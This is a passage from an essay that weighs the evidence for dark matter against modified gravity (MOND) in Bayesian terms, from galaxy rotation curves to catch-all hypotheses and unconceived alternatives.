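The distance r cancels, so the rotation curve is flat. In a galaxy with a visible mass of 100 billion Suns, the speed settles at 200 kilometres per second. The acceleration drops below a₀ about 35,000 light-years from the centre. A galaxy with a sixteenth of that mass rotates at half that speed.

Milgrom designed MOND to give flat rotation curves. He wrote at the time that MOND's success with galaxies and systems of galaxies was the only justification for introducing it (Antoniou 2025, *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*). Astronomers likewise assumed galaxies had whatever dark matter halos would keep the curves flat. The flatness of the curves on its own therefore favours neither theory.

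The rest of the formula was riskier because it ties speed to the fourth root of the visible mass, with the same a₀ in every galaxy, so that the visible matter alone determines the whole rotation curve. Astronomers already knew that brighter galaxies rotate faster, but MOND specified the exact power and included gas as well as stars in the mass. It also implied that galaxies with thinly spread stars, where accelerations are low throughout, should show a large mass discrepancy even near their centres. Astronomers had measured few such galaxies by 1983. When they measured more in the 1990s, they found the large discrepancies MOND predicted.

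Dark matter makes no such definite prediction for a single galaxy. Simulations give a typical halo for each mass, but individual halos vary, and so does the amount of ordinary matter that settles in them.

### The link between visible matter and acceleration

In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert tested MOND's central claim on SPARC, a catalogue of rotation curves for 175 disc galaxies. At each point in a galaxy they compared the measured acceleration with the one the visible matter should cause. The points from all the galaxies fell close to a single curve, called the radial acceleration relation. Da Silva (2026), in *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration*, fitted this curve to all 3,391 points and found a₀ = (1.13 ± 0.02) × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The points typically scatter around the curve by a factor of about 1.4, partly because of errors in distances and in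 the masses of the stars.

MOND requires a relation of this kind. The basic dark matter hypothesis allows it but gives no reason for a halo to follow the visible matter so closely. Several groups have since found similar relations in simulations of galaxy formation with cold dark matter, though Milgrom and others dispute that these match the observed one. McGaugh argues in *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026), a post on his blog Triton Station, that dark matter has to explain MOND's successes naturally and that no current model does. He calls the hope that more detailed simulations will manage it "an unobtainable chimera".

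The tightness of this relation favours MOND, but nobody has calculated by how much. The calculation would require the probability that galaxies formed in cold dark matter would follow it so closely, averaged over the uncertainties in how stars and gas behave. Simulations so far show that this probability is not zero.

Critics have also questioned whether a₀ is the same everywhere. In 2018 Davi Rodrigues and colleagues fitted it separately to each galaxy and found values that disagreed by up to ten standard deviations. McGaugh and colleagues replied that the fits used unsuitable priors for the mass of the stars, and other supporters blamed poor data. In *SPARC galaxies prefer Dark Matter over MOND*, Khelashvili, Rudakovskyi and Hossenfelder (2024) found that the results depend heavily on the prior for a₀. The standard value fell outside the 95% range for 24 of 53 faint, diffuse galaxies with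 a very wide prior, but for only 8 with a prior centred on that value. The second prior is reasonable if earlier data support it, but it assumes some of what is in dispute.

### Bayesian comparisons on galaxy data

Khelashvili and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors for 159 SPARC galaxies. For each galaxy, they averaged the likelihood of the rotation curve over all the uncertain quantities, including the mass of its stars and, for dark matter, the size and concentration of the halo. They tried two kinds of halo. The Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) halo comes from simulations that contain only dark matter, and its density rises steeply towards the centre, in a "cusp". The Burkert halo has a "core" of constant density. In the table, a preference means a Bayes factor of about 3 or more.

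| Constant a₀ | Halo | Galaxies favouring MOND | Galaxies favouring the halo | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, wide prior | NFW (cusp) | 87 | 56 | 16 |
| Free, wide prior | Burkert (core) | 70 | 72 | 17 |
| Fixed at standard value | NFW (cusp) | 81 | 67 | 11 |
| Fixed at standard value | Burkert (core) | 60 | 84 | 15 |

MOND does better than the cusped halos and slightly worse than the cored ones, but the galaxies that favour halos do so by larger margins. With a₀ fixed and a threshold of 100 for the Bayes factor, 69 galaxies favour the cored halo and 25 favour MOND. Galaxies with few or imprecise measurements tend to favour MOND, because the Bayes factor penalises the halo's extra parameters when the data are too weak to separate the theories. Only six galaxies with more than 20 data points and errors below 5% favour MOND over the cusped halo.

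The priors for the halos matter too. Khelashvili and colleagues assigned equal probability to all concentrations from 0 to 1,000, whereas simulations of cold dark matter produce values around 10. They estimate that tripling the range of one parameter cuts a theory's Bayes factor to about a third. If they had stopped at 100, the Bayes factor for halos would have been about ten times higher in every galaxy whose concentration is well below 100, which is more than enough to move a galaxy from one column to another. They checked their results with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a simpler score that penalises the number of parameters but doesn't depend on their ranges, and got similar results overall.

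Da Silva compared the two models on all 175 galaxies using BIC, and the cusped halo scored better in 96 and MOND in 79. When Da Silva required each halo to have roughly the concentration that simulations predict for its mass, the halo scored better in 86 and MOND in 89. The second comparison slightly disadvantages the halo, because BIC still penalizes the concentration as a free parameter. MOND fits worst in massive, bright galaxies with a central bulge, and the cusped halo fits worst in dwarfs whose rotation speeds rise slowly from the centre. The best-fitting halos are also less concentrated than cosmologists expect, typically by a factor of 1.7.

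Counting the galaxies that favour each theory is cruder than multiplying their Bayes factors, but more trustworthy. Multiplying would seem natural for a law that is supposed to hold everywhere, and Da Silva's scores add up to a Bayes factor of about 10⁵⁶⁴ for the free cusped halo over MOND. This number is meaningless because the published errors don't account for gas that moves in warped or non-circular orbits, so neither theory fits most galaxies as closely as the errors would require. As a result, single galaxies can give enormous factors in either direction. IC 2574 gives about 10²¹⁶ in favour of MOND, and F571-8 gives about 10⁸⁷ in favour of the halo.

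Beck (2026), in *For modified gravity, it's the LITTLE THINGS that matter*, compared the theories on 37 dwarf galaxies with a method that depends less on priors, scoring each theory on how well it predicts each data point from the others. Cored halos predicted the data better than MOND by more than four standard deviations overall. Cusped halos did not do significantly better than MOND when a₀ could vary between galaxies. Eighteen galaxies account for most of the advantage of cored halos, and only one clearly favors MOND. Beck calls the result suggestive but not conclusive, partly because many of these dwarfs have irregular gas motions.

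Khelashvili's group and Beck found that the data clearly favoured dark matter mainly when they used cored halos, which simulations of cold dark matter alone did not predict. Da Silva tested only cusped halos, and neither theory was favoured in a clear majority of the galaxies. Astronomers now often attribute cores to exploding stars that drive gas in and out of a galaxy's centre, or to dark matter particles that collide with one another. Both explanations are plausible, but they were later adjustments. A physicist who compares MOND with the halos that cold dark matter predicted in advance should regard the rotation curves as roughly a draw, while one who allows any reasonable halo should count them as moderate evidence for dark matter. Khelashvili's and Da Silva's scores already give MOND an advantage for having fewer free parameters, so its supporters cannot count its simplicity again.

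### Galaxy clusters

Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, studied 106 clusters and found that MOND needs 4 to 10 times less mass than Newton's law but still needs some unseen matter. Combes suggests that this could be ordinary matter that gives off no light, such as dead stars or dense clouds of cold gas. Without extra mass, clusters would need a value of a₀ more than ten times the one that fits galaxies. The missing mass in clusters, which Zwicky found, was the first evidence for dark matter, and it strongly favours dark matter over any theory that has only visible matter.

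The Bullet Cluster supports the same conclusion. When its two clusters collided, their gas clouds ran into each other and slowed down, while the galaxies passed through. MOND in its original form is not relativistic, so it does not predict how light bends. But if visible matter were all there is, light should bend most around the gas, and it bends most around the galaxies instead. Dark matter that rarely collides with anything would have passed through with the galaxies. Antoniou writes that many physicists consider the cluster the most conclusive evidence for dark matter short of detecting a particle.

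However, the Bullet Cluster and ordinary clusters are not independent evidence against MOND. Anyone who accepts that MOND needs unseen matter in clusters can suppose that this matter also passes through collisions, as dead stars or dense gas clouds would. The Bullet Cluster then adds little evidence against the combined theory. Needing unseen matter at all counts more against MOND, because the theory's main attraction was that it did without it. Some other modified gravity theories avoid this problem but face a different one. Beck notes that MOG seems able to explain the Bullet Cluster without dark matter. But in the dwarf galaxies he studies, the version of MOG with the same constants everywhere does worse than every dark matter halo model by about eight standard deviations or more.

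Galaxies with little or no missing mass are also hard for modified gravity to explain, since a law of gravity should apply to every galaxy. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) reports on three faint galaxies about 65 million light-years away, called DF2, DF4 and DF9, whose stars move so slowly that they seem to have little or no dark matter. To explain the first two, astronomers proposed that two galaxies had collided at high speed, and that their gas had separated from their dark matter and formed a trail of new galaxies. If so, the other galaxies in the trail should also lack dark matter. *A Third Galaxy Missing Dark Matter along a Trail of Galaxies* (2026) tested this on DF9, the only other galaxy in the trail for which the measurement was feasible, and the result matched the prediction.

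McGaugh replied in *Ghostly galaxies in the news* (tritonstation, 2026) that the pull of a larger neighbour may have disturbed these galaxies so much that they are slowly expanding and falling apart. Their stars' speeds would then be a poor guide to their mass. In MOND, the gravity of a large neighbour also weakens the extra acceleration inside a small galaxy, which is known as the external field effect. Both effects make the galaxies less improbable under MOND, although its supporters did not predict the trail.

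### The microwave background and relativistic MOND

Cosmology provides the strongest evidence for dark matter. In the hot gas of the early universe, gravity pulled matter together and the pressure of light pushed it apart, which set off sound waves. These waves appear as a series of peaks when cosmologists plot the size of temperature variations in the microwave background against their angular scale. Light exerts no pressure on dark matter, so dark matter kept pulling matter inwards, which made the third peak higher than ordinary matter alone could have.

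Peebles worked out in the 1960s that galaxies could have grown from ordinary matter only if variations in the early universe had been fairly large, about one part in 10,000, but observers did not find them. By the early 1980s, several theorists had shown that much smaller variations would be enough if dark matter existed, and the COBE satellite found these predicted variations in the early 1990s.

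MOND's supporters had one success here. In 1999 McGaugh calculated that in a universe without dark matter the first peak would be about 2.4 times as high as the second. Early measurements came close to this ratio, and cosmologists had to raise their estimate of the amount of ordinary matter to fit them. But the third peak was about as high as the second, while McGaugh's calculation, which assumed standard physics in the early universe, implied a much lower one.

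To predict the peaks at all, modified gravity needs a relativistic theory. In 2004 Jacob Bekenstein published one called TeVeS (tensor–vector–scalar). In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and light from the same merger of two neutron stars, arriving within about two seconds of each other. Antoniou says this conclusively ruled out TeVeS, in which gravitational waves and light would travel differently.

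In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a theory that does fit the peaks, about as well as the standard model. It adds two fields to Einstein's gravity, a scalar field (a single number at each point in space and time) and a vector field (a magnitude and direction at each point). In galaxies these fields produce MOND's extra acceleration, and gravitational waves in the theory travel at the speed of light. In the early universe, the scalar field has almost no pressure and its energy thins out as matter does when space expands, so it has the effect dark matter would have had.

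Skordis and Złośnik's relativistic version of MOND fits the peaks in the cosmic microwave background, but they knew the peaks before they built the theory, and most relativistic versions of MOND would not have produced them. They were also free to choose one of the theory's functions, and the initial amount of its field has to match the density that dark matter would have had. The second adjustment is no worse than in the standard model, where dark matter's density is also a free parameter. The peaks are practically impossible under a theory without such a field, so their likelihood under "some relativistic version of MOND" is roughly the share of those versions, weighted by prior credence, that have one. If a physicist would have given that share 0.1 before the measurements, the peaks favour dark matter by a factor of ten.

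### The growth of structure

The same sound waves would have left strong ripples in the distribution of galaxies if ordinary matter were all there was. The ripples that astronomers see are faint, because about five-sixths of the matter never took part in the waves. In 2011 the cosmologist Scott Dodelson argued that this is a serious problem for modified gravity, because stronger gravity could make galaxies form fast enough but would not remove the ripples. The theory of Skordis and Złośnik avoids the problem because its scalar field took no part in the waves either.

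A newer test measures how galaxies fall towards each other. Moving gas around a galaxy makes the microwave background behind it look slightly hotter or colder, depending on whether the gas is approaching or receding. *A Test of the Gravitational Force Law on Cosmological Scales* (2026) used this effect to estimate how fast pairs of galaxies between 100 and 750 million light-years apart are approaching each other. Gravity weakens with distance as 1/rⁿ, where n = 2 in Newton's law and n = 1 in MOND at low accelerations. The result was n = 2.1 ± 0.3, which is 3.3 standard deviations from MOND's value. If the errors are normally distributed, the data are about 940 times as probable at the best fit for n = 2 as at the best fit for n = 1.

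*Comment on "Test of the Gravitational Force Law on Cosmological Scales"* (2026) objects that the test averaged the accelerations over many pairs before taking the square root, whereas MOND takes the root at each point. The order can make a large difference when some pairs are moving together and others apart. Suppose that two Newtonian accelerations, in units of a₀, are 4 in one direction and 2 in the other. Their average is 1, and its root is 1. Taking the roots first gives 2 and −1.41, which average 0.29. The comment adds that what a proper MOND cosmology would predict for these data is a separate question.

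The objection limits the Bayes factor to a low value. A physicist who thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a correct MOND calculation would fit the data as well as Newton's law does should assign the test a Bayes factor of about 5 against MOND, even if the factor would otherwise be 940.

### Wide binary stars and the Solar System

Wide binaries are pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At about 7,000 times that distance, the pull of a star like the Sun falls to a₀. Any dark matter inside such an orbit would have less than a ten-thousandth of the stars' mass, according to *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025). That is too little to noticeably change their speeds, so dark matter with standard gravity predicts Newtonian orbits. The usual versions of MOND predict that the stars move about 20% faster, even though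 the Milky Way's gravity weakens the effect. Both sides made these predictions before anyone had the data, so wide binaries should be a fair test.

In practice the test is difficult. The orbits take hundreds of thousands of years, so astronomers can only measure the stars' present speeds. A hidden third star makes a pair look too fast, and so does a chance encounter between two unrelated stars. In 2026, astronomers using the same release of data from the Gaia space telescope came to opposite conclusions:

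- In January, *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) reported an anomaly in 36 pairs with accurate velocities in all three dimensions. Gravity appeared to be about 1.6 ± 0.2 times as strong as Newton's law predicts.
- In February, *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) applied strict quality checks to pairs within about 420 light-years and found no speed increase. In the cleanest sample, Newton's law was up to 1,500 times as likely as MOND.
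- In March, *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) also found no anomaly when it modelled the full orbits.
- In July, *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) replied that the anomaly remains if the sample is large enough and covers a wide enough range of accelerations.

These results cannot all be right. The factor of 1,500 holds only if the February analysis dealt properly with hidden stars and bad measurements, and the January result depends on a similar assumption. Someone who thinks both sides equally likely to have made a mistake should leave the odds almost where they were. Gaia's next data release, expected in December 2026, will contain many more pairs and better measurements. A confirmed anomaly would be very strong evidence against standard gravity, because adding dark matter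 could not explain it, but it would not show that dark matter does not exist. A clear null result would lower credence in the usual versions of MOND, although versions that change inertia instead of gravity might still be consistent with it.

The Solar System gives a firmer result. Dark matter predicts nothing unusual there, and MOND should nearly match Newton's law because Saturn's acceleration towards the Sun is about half a million times a₀. How closely it matches depends on the formula that joins the two regimes, which the theory doesn't specify. With the simple formula that Da Silva used for individual galaxies, the Sun would pull every planet with an extra acceleration of about a₀, which spacecraft tracking would have detected. A formula that approaches Newton's law faster avoids this problem. But in the usual versions of MOND the Milky Way's gravity would still slightly distort the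 Sun's field, and tracking of the Cassini spacecraft around Saturn showed no sign of this distortion. Beck reports that the form of MOND that works best for galaxies has substantial difficulties in the Solar System.

### Prediction, falsifiability and the choice made in the 1980s

MOND's supporters think that the usual accounts of the evidence give too little credit for prediction. Milgrom objected in 1983 that the hidden mass required many ad hoc assumptions about its nature and location. Critics call MOND ad hoc too, but the astrophysicist David Merritt replies that it was no more so than dark matter, since scientists added both to existing theory to save it from conflicting data. He and McGaugh think it matters more that MOND then made definite predictions about galaxies that astronomers later confirmed, while dark matter theorists adjusted their halos after each surprise. Supporters also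 argue that no observation of a galaxy could refute dark matter, because some halo will always fit.

In Bayesian terms, the last complaint is partly right, and the Occam factor for the halo parameters already accounts for it. But dark matter is much less flexible in cosmology, where the same few parameters must fit both every peak of the microwave background and the clustering of galaxies. If the third peak had been low, the theory would have failed. MOND is rigid for galaxies but flexible in cosmology, because physicists can choose among many relativistic versions of it. The philosopher Michela Massimi made a similar point in 2018, writing that the standard model works best on large scales and MOND on the scale of galaxies. In 2023 Patrick Duerr and William Wolf concluded more harshly that the theories in MOND's family are severely ad hoc.

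Antoniou gives three reasons why almost everyone chose to work on dark matter in the 1980s, before most of this evidence existed. First, dark matter could solve more problems at once, including missing mass in clusters, flat rotation curves, the stability of spiral galaxies and the growth of structure, whereas MOND at first addressed only the first two. Second, dark matter fitted into general relativity without any change, and particle physicists were already proposing suitable new particles, whereas MOND in its first form violated the conservation of momentum. Third, physicists could look for dark matter particles in independent experiments, while Milgrom admitted that he could not suggest a feasible laboratory test of his idea.

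These are good reasons to work on a theory, but only the first bears much on whether it is true. Antoniou distinguishes working on a theory from accepting it, and thinks that physicists came to accept dark matter later, mainly because of the microwave background and the Bullet Cluster. The early choice to work on dark matter still affects credences, because far fewer people have worked on modified gravity. The lack of a fully successful version is therefore weaker evidence against modified gravity than it would be after forty years of equal effort.

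### How old data became new evidence

The case for dark matter also grew stronger without any new data. In 1974 Jeremiah Ostriker, Jim Peebles and Amos Yahil in the United States, and Jaan Einasto, Ants Kaasik and Enn Saar in Estonia, published short papers that many historians regard as a turning point. Astronomers had known for decades that clusters seemed to lack mass, and radio astronomers had recently found flat rotation curves. This raises what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. If someone is already certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and updating on it with Bayes' theorem leaves their credence in a theory unchanged.

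Allzén (2026), in *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter*, argues that the evidence from galaxy clusters and rotation curves became connected in 1974. Before then, astronomers studied the two as separate problems, each with its own assumptions. Both 1974 papers proposed that every galaxy has a massive halo, so the ratio of a galaxy's mass to its light affects both problems. Ostriker and his colleagues put this ratio at around 200 times the Sun's for giant spirals, and Einasto's group put it at around 100. Astronomers could then learn something about how much mass a cluster should contain from how galaxies rotate, and vice versa.

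A simplified example shows how this can count as evidence. Suppose the ratio could have any of ten equally probable values, and that rotation curves and clusters each pick out one value exactly. If the two problems are unrelated, any particular pair of values has probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. If a single ratio governs both, any particular matching pair has probability 1/10. Agreement between the two values therefore favors the shared halo by a Bayes factor of ten, with no new observation. If the values had disagreed, the factor would have been zero.

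Allzén generalizes this using the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's theory of unification. Measured by the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the support two facts give a hypothesis is the support from each fact separately, plus a term for how much the hypothesis makes each fact informative about the other. In the example, the separate terms are zero, so the whole factor of ten comes from the last term.

Allzén lists three ways the argument could fail. The rotation curves might leave the ratio too uncertain to predict anything about clusters. The halo hypothesis might be so vague that almost any cluster would fit it. Or a rival theory might connect the two kinds of data equally well.

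MOND connects different galaxies very well with a single value of a₀, and it should get the same kind of credit for that. But it does not connect galaxies with clusters, as the 1974 papers did for dark matter, because clusters require a value over ten times larger. By the same standard, this failure counts against MOND unless clusters contain unseen matter.

Allzén also explains why cosmologists accepted the halos more readily than astronomers did. Many cosmologists already had reason to expect extra mass, because they favoured a universe dense enough for space to be closed, partly on philosophical grounds, and there was far too little visible matter for that. Allzén thinks both groups were reasonable, because the cosmologists' assumption had independent motivation and they were willing to give it up. But the assumption was wrong in its original form, since all the matter in the universe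 comes to only about a third of the density they wanted. Anyone whose credence in dark matter still rested on that assumption should have lowered it once cosmologists measured the density.

### Theories that belong to both sides

The philosophers Niels Martens and Dennis Lehmkuhl, who wrote about superfluid dark matter in 2020, think that relativistic theories blur the line between matter and gravity. In Skordis and Złośnik's theory, for example, a scalar field carries energy, clumps, and thins out like matter, but it also determines how strongly visible matter pulls on a star. The microwave background shows that something behaved like cold, pressureless matter in the early universe, but not that it was a particle.

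There are therefore at least three rival hypotheses: dark matter with standard gravity, modified gravity with nothing unseen, and a hybrid that combines a MOND-like law in galaxies with a matter-like field or some unseen matter. Suppose a physicist of the early 1980s gave them credences of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, respectively. Suppose also that the evidence from cosmology and clusters is a million times less probable under modified gravity with nothing unseen than under dark matter, and ten times less probable under a hybrid than under dark matter, since theorists had to design hybrids to fit that evidence.

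Two judgements remain: how probable the regularities of galaxies are under dark matter compared with MOND or a hybrid, and how strongly evidence from the Solar System and wide binaries counts against a MOND-like law. The table shows the results for two illustrative values of each. The credence in modified gravity without unseen matter is below 0.0001 in every row.

| Galaxy regularities under dark matter, relative to MOND | Solar System and wide binaries under MOND, relative to dark matter | Credence in dark matter with standard gravity | Credence in a hybrid |
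|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Someone who agrees with McGaugh that dark matter can hardly explain the galaxies should therefore raise their credence in a hybrid rather than in the idea that visible matter is all there is. The credence in a hybrid depends most on how likely cold dark matter was to produce galaxies that follow the radial acceleration relation so closely, and nobody has calculated that probability. Better simulations could narrow it down if astronomers settle how to model stars and gas before they compare the results with the relation.

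## Leaving room for a theory nobody has thought of

The credences in dark matter, modified gravity and the hybrids add up to 1 only because the comparison leaves out every other possibility. No physicist of the early 1980s could have put even a small credence on the theory Skordis and Złośnik published in 2021. A theory just as unfamiliar today may yet explain the missing mass, and credence in it belongs under the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories on the list is right.

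### A hypothesis without a likelihood

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation. They define the catch-all as the set of all the functions that no known theory produces. Some of these functions make the actual evidence almost certain, and others make it almost impossible. Nobody knows how to weight them, so the catch-all as a whole has no definite likelihood.

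Suppose dark matter starts with a credence of 0.8, modified gravity with 0.1 and the catch-all with 0.1. A piece of evidence has a probability of 0.5 under dark matter, 0.05 under modified gravity and an unknown q under the catch-all.

| q | Dark matter | Modified gravity | None of these | Dark matter against modified gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.010 | 0.198 | 80 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 80 to 1 |
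| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 80 to 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 80 to 1 |

The credence in dark matter depends on q, although the odds between the two stated theories do not. In this example the credence ranges only from 0.79 to 0.99, because the catch-all started small and the evidence was fairly probable under dark matter. But detailed evidence, such as the exact heights of the peaks in the microwave background, is improbable in advance under any theory with free parameters. If the likelihoods were 0.001 and 0.0001 instead of 0.5 and 0.05, the credence in dark matter could be anything from 0.008 to 0.99.

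Small disagreements about q also build up. After ten independent pieces of evidence, each with the original likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.05, the credence in dark matter is 0.99 if q is 0.4 each time and 0.56 if q is 0.6.

The broader the listed hypotheses, the less credence the catch-all should get. If the list is "there is unseen matter" and "the law of gravity or motion is wrong", hardly anything lies outside it. If the list is WIMPs, axions, sterile neutrinos, primordial black holes and MOND, the catch-all also includes every kind of dark matter particle nobody has proposed.

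### Reserving credence or comparing only stated theories

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis to stay open-minded. Bayes' theorem cannot raise a credence of zero, so a physicist whose credences in dark matter and modified gravity sum to 1 could never come to believe anything else. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice that only logical truths and falsehoods should get credences of 1 and 0.

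Shimony put no number on the catch-all. Giving it one creates a reserve from which each new theory can take its prior while the older theories keep theirs. John Earman, who in 1992 called this "shaving off" the new theory, objected that later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If the reserve is 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.05, the fifth 0.003 and the tenth 0.0001. The tenth theory would need about 500 times as much support from the evidence as the first, only because somebody thought of it later. Earman also doubted that shaving off could describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from anything before it.

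Wesley Salmon's 1990 approach avoids the reserve by comparing only theories that somebody has stated. In the example, he would report only the odds of 80 to 1. This is sound advice for choosing between dark matter and modified gravity, but some decisions depend on one theory's absolute credence. An agency considering a 100-tonne xenon detector needs to know how probable WIMPs are, which it cannot work out from the odds of WIMPs against axions alone.

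A likelihood ratio can also be enormous when both theories are false. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is careless, so it is more than three million times as probable if the kitchen is careless. She then realises that the test strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. The result is 3,125 times as probable on that explanation as on carelessness. Even if she had thought contaminated strips a thousand times less probable than carelessness beforehand, she should now think them about three times as probable.

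### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn want a rule for what the inspector should do at that point. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't provide one, because contaminated strips were not among her hypotheses and so had no credence to update. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" always includes a catch-all hypothesis but doesn't assign it a numerical credence.

In the version they call vocal, the unknown quantities stay in the formulas as symbols. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and x its likelihood. In the missing mass example, the two stated theories share the remaining 1 − τ in the ratio 8 to 1, so the posterior of dark matter is

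0.444(1 − τ) / [0.45(1 − τ) + τx].

The figures in the table come from setting τ to 0.1 and x to q, but Wenmackers and Romeijn would not give either symbol a value. The silent version omits both symbols and gives each credence on the assumption that one of the stated theories is true. Dark matter then has a credence of 0.988 and modified gravity 0.012.

When someone formulates a new theory, it gets a credence and the credences of the existing theories all shrink in the same proportion. Suppose a third theory appears that gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, and physicists judge in retrospect that it deserved a prior of 0.1 among the three. Its posterior is 0.11. Without any new observation, dark matter falls from 0.988 to 0.879 and modified gravity from 0.012 to 0.011, while the odds between them stay at 80 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday work and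 the vocal one whenever the list of theories changes, because only the vocal one specifies how old evidence bears on the new theory.

They also answer Earman's worry about shrinking priors. If the catch-all has no definite credence, its credence may be as close to 1 as one likes, so new theories cannot use it up. They concede that the worry returns as soon as someone assigns the catch-all a definite credence.

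The credences are all conditional on the true theory being on the list, so the method doesn't give an overall probability that dark matter exists. Its proponents openly accept this limitation. A physicist who wants that probability still has to estimate how likely that condition is to hold.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn loses a guarantee that ordinary Bayesianism has. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will, given enough data, come to predict as well as someone who knows it. The open-minded method can fail to do this because people can keep adding false theories that fit past data too closely. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 20 times, and a theorist then proposes that a hidden law required exactly those results. The proposal gives the data a probability of 1, against about one in a million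 for a fair coin. It will soon fail, but the theorist can then propose another law that fits all the results so far.

Under the paper's repair, a new theory can gain credence relative to its rivals only from data seen after it was proposed. This protects against the coin theorist, but it would also require the inspector to run another test before blaming the strips, whereas Wenmackers and Romeijn think the five dishes are enough.

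For theories of the missing mass, a course between these two is better. A new theory should get credit for fitting old data, but its retrospective prior should be low if physicists chose its form to fit those data. This applies the Occam factor to a theory whose possible versions nobody listed in advance. The contaminated-strips explanation deserves a fairly high prior because it is simple and the inspector did not have to tune it. Skordis and Złośnik's theory deserves a lower one because they chose a function in it after the peaks were known.

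Open-minded Bayesianism does not say when to start looking for a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically do so when the evidence is very improbable under every theory on the list and other outcomes would have been more probable. By that standard, the microwave background gives cosmologists little reason to look, since dark matter fits it well. But Merritt (2021), in *Feyerabend's rule and dark matter*, defends Paul Feyerabend's claim that scientists can recognise some anomalies as refutations only after someone develops an alternative theory. He thinks this has happened repeatedly to the standard cosmological model. The radial acceleration relation is a plausible example, because without MOND astronomers would have had much less reason to look for a single acceleration scale in every galaxy. A lack of obvious anomalies is therefore weaker evidence against unknown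 theories than it seems.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists should expect such theories to exist. His argument about unconceived alternatives has four premises:

- Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have eliminated its rivals.
- Elimination supports the surviving theory only if the true theory was probably among those considered.
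- Scientists of the past repeatedly failed to think of theories that would have fitted their evidence as well as the one they accepted, including some that their successors adopted.
- Today's scientists are not much better at thinking of all the alternatives.

If all four are true, there are probably theories nobody has formulated that fit today's evidence as well as the accepted ones do.

The premise about elimination fits the missing mass better than it fits most of physics. Repeated laboratory detections of a particle with a definite mass would give physicists much more than a process of elimination to go on. But they have no such detections of dark matter, and the case for it depends heavily on the failure of known kinds of matter and known changes to gravity to explain the observations.

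The requirement that the true theory be among those considered is easier to meet for broad hypotheses. A physicist can be right that unseen matter exists without having thought of the right particle, but that claim is less informative than one that specifies the particle.

The historical premise depends on which episodes one counts. There are also far more scientists today than in the past, and many theorists make their living by inventing alternatives. Few of them work on modified gravity, so this reply is weaker there.

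*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts Stanford's problem in terms of probability. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should start with about as much credence as the best theory. Even if evidence then eliminates every other known theory, the best theory's credence can never rise above about 1/2. According to the argument, evidence also cannot lower the catch-all's credence, because the catch-all contains a theory as plausible as the best one, and it is hard to see how anything could count against a theory nobody has stated.

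The limit of 1/2 applies when such an alternative almost certainly exists. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that exactly one equally good alternative exists and a 0.7 chance that none does. If one of the available theories must be true, the limit is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If three equally good alternatives certainly existed, the limit would be 0.25.

Evidence can lower the catch-all's credence if most of the theories in it would make that evidence improbable, even if a few would fit it perfectly. This is because the catch-all's likelihood is an average over all those theories. Clusters and the microwave background, for example, give similar ratios of unseen to ordinary matter, roughly five to one or a little more. An unknown error in physics could have shown up differently in each. Galaxies give less support of this kind, because a halo can be fitted to each one separately.

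Suppose that 0.02 of the catch-all's 0.1 belongs to unknown theories that imitate cold dark matter in cosmology and clusters, and 0.08 to all other unknown theories. Suppose also that the evidence has a probability of 0.5 under dark matter and its imitators, 0.05 under modified gravity and 0.001 under the other unknown theories. The posterior probabilities are then 0.96 for dark matter, 0.02 for the imitators and 0.0002 for the other unknown theories. The physicist still has to judge how much of the catch-all consists of imitators, but that is easier than estimating q. Any unknown theory that survives the evidence must behave much like unseen matter on large scales.

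### The no-alternatives argument

The limit of 0.85 came from a guess about how many alternatives exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether scientists can have evidence about that number. They argue that when scientists search hard for an alternative and fail to find one, this supports the existing theory. They call this evidence non-empirical because the theory does not predict whether anyone will think of a rival.

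Their argument uses four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative with considerable effort and have not found one.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions for future experiments.
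- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' ability and resources.

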